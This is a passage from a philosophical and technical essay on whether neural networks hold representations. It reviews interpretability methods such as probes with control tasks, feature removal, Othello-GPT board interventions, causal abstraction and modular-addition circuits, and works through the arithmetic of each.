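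### The same argument about language models

Cameron Yetman argues in *Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) that representations partly drive the behaviour of language models, and that memorisation and table look-up can't account for all of it. A look-up table alone is a poor explanation of good answers to new questions, but the alternatives include methods such as comparing a question with stored examples. Success on new inputs is therefore not enough to show that a model has representations of any particular kind, and we have to examine its internal states to find out.

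In *Can Structural Correspondences Ground Real World Representational Content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iwan Williams argues that a correspondence between a model's states and things in the world makes the states represent those things only if the model exploits the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. This raises a difficulty for a system whose inputs, outputs and training data are all text, because its tasks seem to be about text too.

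Suppose that a model's internal states for city names are arranged like the cities on a map. To explain how well the model predicts the next word in travel guides, it may be enough to say that this arrangement matches the way the guides describe the cities. But an explanation of how it reliably tells travellers which of two cities is further north has to mention the cities' actual positions, because they make the answers right. The same states can play a part in both explanations, so what we should say they represent depends on which success we are explaining. The second explanation also requires evidence that the model uses the arrangement to produce its answers.

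### Which questions need a representational role

The table sorts some questions about the zip code network by what it takes to answer them.

| Question | What an answer needs |
|---|---|
| Why did the network output 7 for this image? | Causal roles |
| What would change if we removed the third feature map? | Causal roles |
| Why does the layout suit handwriting better than a plain network's does? | The design and facts about handwriting |
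| Why do these particular weights help it to read digits? | A relation between internal states and the digits |
| At which layer did a misreading begin? | Such a relation, and a standard for when a state is wrong |
| Is a state that meets both requirements really a representation, or a relay that happens to be useful? | Disputed |
| Does the map mark strokes or changes in brightness? | Disputed, where both explain the successes equally well |

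For a question that isn't in the table, an investigator can start by removing every word about the domain from the proposed answer. If what remains still answers the question, the question was about causal roles, and the answer didn't need to mention representation. If it doesn't, the investigator can add the weaker claim that a state correlates with some feature of the digits and that the network succeeds because of this. That is enough for most questions about success, and calling the relation "representation" is then a convenient abbreviation, though Ramsey and Egan would resist it for different reasons. The abbreviation is justified when the explanation has to treat a state as mistaken, as with the crease in the envelope.

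Either way, even the weaker form is a claim that could be false. It is true only if the state correlates with that feature of the digits and the right answers depend on that correlation.

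## Testing whether a layer's states represent something in the domain

Beer's first condition requires internal configurations that we can reliably identify and usefully interpret as representing aspects of the domain. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, shows how an experimenter could check such a claim about a language model. She gives three criteria for saying that a layer's states represent a feature of the input, such as whether a word is a noun:

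- Information: the states carry information about the feature.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: a state can, at least in principle, get the feature wrong.

The seesaw network shows why the first criterion isn't enough. With loads of 1, 3, 2 and 2, its first layer holds *L* = 5 and *R* = 6. Anyone who knows these numbers can work out the total turning force, 11, as easily as the difference. But if we replace 5 and 6 with 8 and 9, the total rises to 17 and the output is still 1. The layer carries information about the total that the network never uses, so the total can't help explain why the network succeeds.

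### A test for each criterion

| Criterion | What the experimenter does | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Trains a probe to predict the feature from the states | The probe predicts well on new inputs | No suitable probe does |
| Use | Makes a state less informative about the feature and leaves the rest of it alone | The output gets worse in the expected way | The output stays the same, or gets worse in an unrelated way |
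| Misrepresentation | Takes an input that the network gets wrong and changes the state so that probes give the feature's true value | The output improves | The mistake remains |

Removing information from a layer's states should change the output in the way we'd expect from losing that information. Suppose a language model has read "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we remove the information that the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, we have probably disturbed its information about tense.

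For the third test, Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher who suspects that BERT has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb changes the state so that probes classify the word as a noun, then checks whether BERT gives "grammatical" a higher probability. If it doesn't, this mistake has some other cause, though the same states might still misrepresent other words.

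Some philosophers would drop the third criterion. Yetman argues that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself, so a list of criteria for diagnosing representation doesn't need it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes criteria for beliefs, also treats it as redundant for that purpose. The test is still worth running, because a successful correction shows that changing the state can improve the output as well as spoil it, which is further evidence that the network uses the state.

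### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

To train a probe for parts of speech, an experimenter runs sentences through the network, records one layer's state at each word, and pairs each state with the word's correct label. The experimenter then trains the probe on some of these pairs, without changing the network. The score is the probe's accuracy on the remaining pairs. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. Other probes have hidden layers of their own.

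The probe also learns, so its success doesn't prove that the layer represents the property being tested. The pixels of a handwritten digit carry all the information that the zip code network has about it, and a powerful enough probe trained on the pixels would be another digit reader. Similarly, a language model's state at the word "dog" nearly always identifies the word, so a probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and score well even if nothing in the state marks nouns as such.

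*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can do by memorising. Its control task gives every distinct word a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech, and the word keeps that label wherever it occurs, so "dog" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its label. The paper calls the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

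They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. All the figures are percentages or differences between them.

| Probe tested by Hewitt and Liang | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is the most accurate by a tenth of a percentage point. But it also reaches 92.8% accuracy on a task unrelated to grammar, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe gives better evidence, although it can also memorise a lot.

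Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which would help a probe that memorises.

Later researchers have criticised the control task. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that it is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible probe just memorises labels. Jiaoda Li and colleagues found a different problem in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where they used a prompt to get the labels from the language model itself. Their method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This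 made it look like the least selective of their probes, although their other comparisons suggested the opposite. They questioned the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe, since states that make a word easy to recognise also help with random labels.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov measure how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the states, which avoids choosing a probe by its selectivity. If the labels follow a simple regularity in the states, the receiver can learn it from a few examples and predict most of the rest, so the message is short, while random labels for thousands of words require a long one.

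A control also has to match the shortcut a probe might use, which is not always the identity of a word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning would recover an answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

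### Removing one kind of information

To test whether a network uses its information about a feature, an experimenter has to remove that information from a state that also represents other features. A common method, iterative null space projection, trains a linear probe to predict the feature and then removes the part of every state that the probe uses. It repeats these steps on what remains until no linear probe can predict the feature.

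Harding points out two weaknesses in this kind of deletion. A probe with hidden layers may still detect the feature after the deletion, so later layers might detect it too. The deletion can also damage information about other features. Suppose one probe reads a noun's number from the sum of two units, and another reads something about sentence structure from the first unit alone. Deleting the sum from the state (4, 2) leaves (1, −1), which lowers the second probe's reading from 4 to 1, even though the deletion was meant to remove only the noun's number.

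She recommends training probes for other plausible features and checking that their readings hardly change. It also helps to compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. Another option is an interchange intervention, which copies in the state from a different input, but this assumes that the network represented the other input correctly.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Yanai Elazar and colleagues deleted features from BERT, and deleted random directions as a control. They found that a probe's accuracy on a feature did not predict how much deleting the feature worsened BERT's word predictions. An experimenter therefore still has to test whether the network uses a feature, even when a probe predicts it accurately.

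### NETtalk's vowels and consonants

The best-known early attempt to interpret hidden states came before any of these controls. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described NETtalk in *Parallel Networks That Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987). The network received seven letters at a time and had to pronounce the middle one. It had 80 hidden units and 26 output units, which represented stress and features of speech such as tongue position.

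Sejnowski and Rosenberg took each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as the *c* in "cat", and averaged the hidden states it produced. They then grouped the most similar averages, grouped those groups, and so on, until the last two groups were the vowels and the consonants. When they repeated this with networks trained from different random starting weights, the trained weights were completely different but the groupings were much the same.

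This is good evidence that the configurations can be reliably identified, which is half of what Beer requires. It also fits Shea's proposal that clusters of activations carry content, since no single weight or unit stayed the same across networks.

The grouping of hidden states is weaker evidence that NETtalk represents vowels as vowels. The outputs already describe vowels and consonants by largely different features, so the correct outputs would probably form two groups anyway, and the hidden states may only reflect this. The grouping also doesn't show whether the network uses the distinction. To test that, an experimenter could move a consonant's state towards the vowel group and see whether the network pronounces something more like a vowel. Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged the network by changing its weights at random, but such damage affects everything at once.

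### The order of features in BERT

Older programs for analysing text often labelled the parts of speech first, then parsed the sentence, picked out names, worked out who did what to whom (the semantic roles), and decided which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found that information about these features becomes available in the same order through BERT's layers.

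One of their measures starts with a probe that can use only BERT's input layer, then gives each new probe access to one more layer. The "expected layer" is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by how much each layer improves the score. Suppose the score is 80 with the input layer alone, 88 with layer 1 added, and 90 from layer 2 on. The improvements are 8 and 2, so the expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 1.2. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the expected layer was about 3.4 for parts of speech and about 9.5 for coreference.

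Individual sentences did not always follow the average order. In a sentence about a player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classified Toronto as a place. After probes at higher layers identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the classification changed to an organisation, which is correct for a sports team. Tenney and colleagues conclude from such cases that BERT can revise low-level decisions based on higher-level ones.

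Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that it did not firmly support a pipeline. Their probe, GridLoc, also takes account of a word's position in the sentence, the stage of the probe's training and the random numbers it started from. With it they found stronger regularities than those linked to depth. They dispute that layer depth is the best way to explain BERT's organisation, but not that this organisation is linguistic.

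Their caution seems justified, because an expected layer can mislead. If a feature's score rises by eight points at layer 1 and four points at layer 10, its expected layer is 4, where the score did not change. The ELMo figures also show that accuracy and selectivity can rank two layers differently.

Even a perfectly orderly result would show only that information about parts of speech is easy to read off at earlier layers than information about coreference. A componential explanation of BERT as a pipeline needs the further claim that the layers dealing with coreference rely on the information about parts of speech.

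### The board in an Othello network

A network trained on a board game allows much stronger tests, because the domain is small and we know its rules. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves to predict the next move. They never gave it the board or the rules. After training on millions of randomly generated games, it predicted an illegal move about 0.01% of the time.

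They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% on the trained network, but 26.2% on an untrained copy. The untrained copy serves a similar purpose to a control task, since it shows that these probes could not recover the board unless the network had been trained.

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its states until the probe reported one square differently, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per board, against 2.68 when they left the states unchanged. The adjustment worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, where the network can't have memorised the right moves, with 0.06 errors against 2.59.

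*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses this network to illustrate how probes bear on theories that equate representation with carrying information. On such a theory, the probe results alone would provide most of the evidence needed to show representation. By Harding's stricter criteria, the interventions are the important evidence. They also bear on misrepresentation, because they gave the network states that were wrong about the game, and it made the mistakes expected of someone who saw the wrong board.

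The linear probes failed partly because of the labels the experimenters chose. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes are over 99% accurate in the later layers if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". "Mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is.

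Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the experimenter labels the discs. Call a disc "mine" if it belongs to the player whose turn it is, and "yours" otherwise. Let *m* be 1 for my discs and −1 for yours, and let *p* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when *m* × *p* is 1. A linear probe can add multiples of *m* and *p* but can't multiply them together, so it can read "mine" but not "black". The network predicts both players' moves, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". Using these labels, Nanda and colleagues could change the board represented in the network's states by adding or subtracting a direction. A probe may therefore fail simply because the experimenter chose a feature that is natural to people but that the network doesn't represent linearly.

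Passing these tests doesn't show how the network computes the board state. A person would update the board move by move, but eight layers can't make sixty updates one after another. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others, 2024) reports evidence that the network uses many local rules, roughly like "if someone has just played on this square and these neighbours are occupied, mark them as the opponent's". The network seems to compute the board state by combining many such rules.

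### Interventions that use the wrong route

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted output and still be misleading. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) with a network small enough to check by hand. It receives a number *x* and has three hidden units:

- *h*₁ = *x*, but nothing later depends on it
- *h*₂ = 0 for every input, though the output would respond if it changed
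- *h*₃ = *x*
- output: *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The network gets its answer from *h*₃. For an input of 3, the state is (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. For an input of 5, the state is (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5.

Now suppose an experimenter suspects that the direction (1, 1, 0), an equal mixture of *h*₁ and *h*₂, represents *x*. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on 3 but replaces the part of the state along this direction with the corresponding part from the run on 5. The new state is (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as the hypothesis predicts. But the intervention worked by switching on *h*₂, which the network never uses, and so passing information from the idle unit *h*₁ to the output.

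Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, including in the recall of facts. They suggest that it helps explain why a successful edit is such weak evidence of where a model stores a fact. To check for this pattern, they remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers. In the small network, only *h*₂ remains, and it is 0 for both inputs, so exchanging it has no effect.

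Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They showed that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition, so the check may reject good explanations. They also attributed the cases in language models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

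Neither side's case refutes the arithmetic above, but it isn't clear how often real experiments go wrong this way. The risk seems greatest when experimenters search for the direction that changes the output most, because such a search will find *h*₂ if possible. Including *h*₂ wouldn't help a probe trained only to read *x*, because *h*₂ never varies. This is somewhat reassuring about the Othello experiments, in which the probes were trained to read the board and not to change the moves.

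### States that a language model can put into words

In these experiments, the experimenters chose the features, which were parts of speech or squares on a board. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) instead takes its features from the model's own vocabulary, and mainly studies Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates which words a state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the state would change the model's final states at the same position and after it, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This gives a matrix *J* for the layer. Applied to a state *h*, the lens is

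softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

where *W* is the model's own table for turning final states into a score for each token, "norm" is a rescaling step, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list describe the state. Nobody trains the lens on labels, so it can't memorise them as a probe can. But it only covers ideas that a single token can name.

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, regardless of how many the model has. In the first third, the lens gives mostly noise. From about layer 38 to 92, it shows abstract words that persist from one position to the next. After that, it mainly shows the next word of the output.

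The lens might fail in early layers, so they also tested this boundary without it. They filled the blank in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of the input vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the state changed smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. This shows a change at that depth without relying on the lens.

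The interventions tested whether the model uses what its states represent. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Exchanging the state's "spider" and "ant" components changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this, the answer that fit the swapped-in concept ranked first in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

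The direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8", and then the exchange would have changed the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers at various depths. Exchanging the unspoken step took effect about 17 layers earlier on their scale than exchanging the answers did, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8".

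They also exchanged "France" and "China" in prompts that asked for the capital, the language, the continent and so on. An exchange that only switched on some unused route to one answer would be unlikely to give the right answer to each question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, so the lens captures some of the model's concepts much better than others.

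The words in the lens account for at most 10% of the variation in each state. To test whether this part matters more than the rest, Gurnee and colleagues represented each unspoken step separately, as the average of the states from prompts that implied it. They split each average into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the lens part, which held only about 10–15% of the variance, changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers. A probe that reads the whole state could therefore rely mostly on information that has little direct effect on these answers.

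The words "global workspace" in the title come from a theory of consciousness in the brain, but Anthropic's researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), while the work was still changing, and their questions prompted some of the changes. Independent checks of the method are still limited. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, describes reproducing a small example on an open model.

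One experiment shows that a representation can be present without the model using it for a given task. The model read passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task was. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model identify the passage as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence.

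The model needs information about the language to continue the text in it, and presumably gets this from some other part of its states. By Harding's criteria, which apply to one task at a time, the lens direction represents the language when the model names an author but not when it continues the text. Yetman objects that tying representation to particular tasks makes claims about it less general and loses some explanatory power. We could instead say that the direction represents Spanish throughout, but only some tasks use it. An explanation of why the model continues in the right language would still have to leave that direction out.

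## Testing whether the parts transform representations as an algorithm would

Beer's second condition is that we can usefully interpret the components as transforming representations by the steps of a procedure. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful to a network if it gives the same outputs. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its steps also match the network's internal states, layer by layer. For example, the explanation of the original seesaw network is only behaviourally faithful to that network's twin.

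### Intervening in the network and in the algorithm

To test whether the steps match, researchers often use causal abstraction, a relation between a network and a simpler algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the theory in general form. The version that researchers mostly apply to networks needs:

- an algorithm, written as named variables with a rule for calculating each one from earlier ones
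- a map that assigns some of the network's units to each variable and translates their activations into a value of that variable (it can leave units out)
- a matching rule that pairs interventions on those units with interventions on the variables.

Suppose *i* is an intervention on the network *N*, *ω*(*i*) is the matching intervention on the algorithm *A*, and *τ* translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

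*τ*(*N* after *i*) = *A* after *ω*(*i*)

for every intervention that has a match. In other words, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening.

For example, we can set *L* to 12 in the original seesaw network while the loads are 1, 3, 2 and 2. *R* is still 6, so the output is 6. The map translates these values into a left-hand force of 12, a right-hand force of 6 and an imbalance of 6. Setting the left-hand force to 12 in the algorithm gives the same imbalance.

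### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that receives three numbers and outputs their sum. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. The paper tests this hypothesis with an interchange intervention, which runs the network on a "base" input but replaces one of its states with the value that state has on a "source" input.

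Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), the source is (4, 5, 6), and a researcher thinks a certain state holds the sum of the first two numbers. On the source, that state should hold 9, so moving it into the base run should change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

An ablation could show that the output depends on this state, but not what the state contributes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. They argue that to establish a role, researchers should specify the operation a component performs and derive predictions that distinguish that operation from the alternatives.

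The prediction of 12 is a weak test of the hypothesis. Suppose a network instead adds the last two numbers and then adds the first. It gives the same output as the hypothesized algorithm for every input. On the source, its intermediate state is 5 + 6 = 11, and moving that state into the base run gives 1 + 11 = 12. The wrong hypothesis passes because the first and third numbers are both 3 larger in the source than in the base. If the source is (4, 5, 9) instead, the hypothesis still predicts 12, but this network outputs 1 + 14 = 15.

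One pair of inputs is therefore weak evidence, and researchers usually test many. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of tests in which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (1/*n*) Σ **1**[*N*(*b*, *s*) = *A*(*b*, *s*)]

Here *n* is the number of pairs. *N*(*b*, *s*) is the network's output on the base *b* with the chosen state taken from the source *s*, and *A*(*b*, *s*) is the algorithm's output on *b* with the matching variable taken from *s*. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

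If each of the three numbers is a digit from 0 to 9, there are a thousand possible inputs and a million pairs of inputs. The network that adds the first two numbers first scores 100%. The other network scores 6.7%, because the two predictions match only when the first and third numbers change by the same amount.

A wrong hypothesis scores much higher when there are few possible answers. In a yes-or-no task, many swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so even a state with no effect can score well. In their language experiments, Geiger and colleagues calculated success rates only from swaps that change the answer.

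Designers can also use the comparison as a training goal. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to train a network so that its internal structure implements a chosen algorithm.

### From sums to sentences

Geiger and colleagues then tested whether BERT could tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "some" and "not" in complicated ways. BERT classified 88% of new sentence pairs correctly, compared with 46% for an LSTM, an older kind of network.

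Their algorithm compares the sentences phrase by phrase. It might work out how "happy baker" relates to "baker", combine that with the comparison of the verbs, and continue until it has compared the whole sentences. To find where BERT compares the object phrases, for example, they moved states from one sentence pair to another and checked whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicted.

They tested all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples and looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap agreed with the algorithm. For most steps of the algorithm, BERT had a location that passed on a substantial set of examples, and the LSTM's sets were much smaller. The best location for the object phrases was in the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in one of the sentences, but probes found the relation between these phrases at nearly every location tested.

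This is good evidence that BERT uses some of the algorithm's intermediate results. But the explanation covers only the examples in the set, and the researchers chose the set and the location after seeing which swaps worked. They also tested each step separately, using a different simplified version of the algorithm for each, so the results don't show that BERT performs all the steps in order on any one sentence pair.

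### Adding on a circle

Neel Nanda and colleagues gave a much more complete account of a smaller network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network receives *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and predicts the answer at the equals sign.

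They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but became accurate on the others only much later, a delay that researchers call grokking. Its success on new pairs suggests that it had found a general method, which Nanda and colleagues identified.

The method resembles adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the dial starts again after 12. The network uses several dials, each with 113 positions. On the dial with frequency *k*, adding one to a number moves it *k*/113 of a turn. The number *a* is therefore at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and its coordinates are cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*).

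To add two numbers, the network has to add their angles. Adding their coordinates doesn't do this, but multiplying them in the right combinations does:

- cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
- sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score, using a similar identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

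This equals 1 if *c* is the right answer and is smaller for every other *c*.

| Part of the network | What its states represent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, which turns tokens into numbers | The position of *a* or *b* on each dial | Supplies the sines and cosines |
| Attention | Both positions, partly multiplied together | Brings *a* and *b* together at the equals sign |
| Feed-forward part | The position of *a* + *b* on each dial | Completes the products |
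| Output weights | A score for each answer *c* | Compare the position of the sum with that of *c* |

With perfect arithmetic, one dial would be enough to identify the right answer, but the margin over some wrong answers would be tiny. On the dial with frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high lands 1/113 of a turn from the right place and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Nanda and colleagues found that their main network used five "key frequencies": 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

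Evidence for this account comes from every part of the network. Nanda and colleagues found only six frequencies with non-negligible magnitude in the embedding, and five of them were the key frequencies. Formulas built from sines and cosines of a single frequency closely fitted 433 of the 512 feed-forward units. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores.

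They also changed the network to test whether it depended on these patterns. Replacing the activations of the 433 units with the values from the formulas raised the loss (the measure of error used in training) by only 3%. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the output scores made the network perform substantially worse. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by about 70%, so the rest of the scores seems to have been mostly noise.

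These tests are more informative here than an ordinary interchange intervention on the sum. The answer depends only on *a* + *b*, so moving a state that contains all the information about the sum would produce the source's answer however the network represented the sum. A sharper test would move a single dial and compare all 113 scores with those the formula predicts.

This network comes close to fully meeting Beer's second condition. The main difficulty is that attention and the feed-forward part share the multiplication, so the network's parts don't correspond exactly to the algorithm's steps. Nanda and colleagues also did not explain how units that can only add their inputs and discard negative totals approximate a product so well.

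### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks don't always solve this task in the same way. They call Nanda and colleagues' method the clock and a second method the pizza. The pizza method appeared in networks whose attention had to give both numbers equal weight.

The pizza method starts by averaging the two positions, which requires no multiplication. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. Both pairs add up to 6. The numbers 8 and 10 add up to 18, which is also 6 on a clock, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying that line, and opposite slices of the pizza give the same answer.

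The two methods should produce different scores. The point halfway between 1 and 5 is closer to the centre than the point halfway between 2 and 4, and the point halfway between 0 and 6 is exactly at the centre, where it has no direction. So the score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are with the pizza method, by a factor of |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| on each dial, but not with the clock method. A network can still get every answer right with the pizza method, because two numbers on opposite sides of one dial are usually closer together on another.

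Zhong and colleagues found networks of each kind, some that seemed to use both methods at once, and others that used more complicated procedures. Small changes in the network's width or attention strength could change which method it learned. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained the feed-forward part of the pizza networks by showing that its units together approximate the area under a curve, with each unit contributing roughly one rectangle.

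More recent work disputes that the two algorithms are distinct. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks all follow one general scheme, in which each group of units narrows down the answer differently and only the right answer fits all the groups. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied all the units for each frequency together, across hundreds of trained networks. They conclude that networks with equal attention and those with learned attention form equivalent representations and implement the same algorithm.

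Part of this disagreement is about the level of description. "Use several dials and choose the answer that fits them all" describes both the clock and the pizza, and it explains why the networks need more than one frequency, but not why a network might be less confident about 1 + 5 than about 2 + 4. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also make a factual claim, that ordinary training doesn't produce the sharp contrast Zhong and colleagues described. Their result depends on treating all the units for a frequency as one component, while the case for two algorithms relied more on individual units and on how the outputs respond to the inputs.

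### Many explanations of the same network

These researchers disagree, but they studied different networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search exhaustively to ask whether even a single network has only one explanation that passes the usual tests.

One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler operations compute this function. One checks whether at least one input is 1 but not both. Another checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

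Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that still gave all the right answers when the rest of the network was removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit. Like Shagrir's three-level device, one unit can have two readings because whether it performs AND or OR depends on which activations we count as "on".

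They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for units that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm. In other networks trained on simple logical tasks, widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms.

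Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks. The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count separately even if they differ only by a connection that does nothing. Two explanations that place the same step in different units can also both be true, because a network may perform a step twice. But this can't explain how the exclusive-or network passed as an implementation of two different algorithms.

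Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a network could use any explanation that helps with that. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. A componential explanation has to do more than help with prediction or control, because it assigns particular roles to particular parts.

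### When the map does the work

The freedom to choose a map between the network and the algorithm creates a further problem. Suppose a network's hidden layer copies the numbers *x*, *y* and *z*, and its output unit adds all three at once. No component adds only two of them. But we can also describe the hidden state by the sum *x* + *y*, the difference *x* − *y*, and *z*, which is only a reversible change of coordinates.

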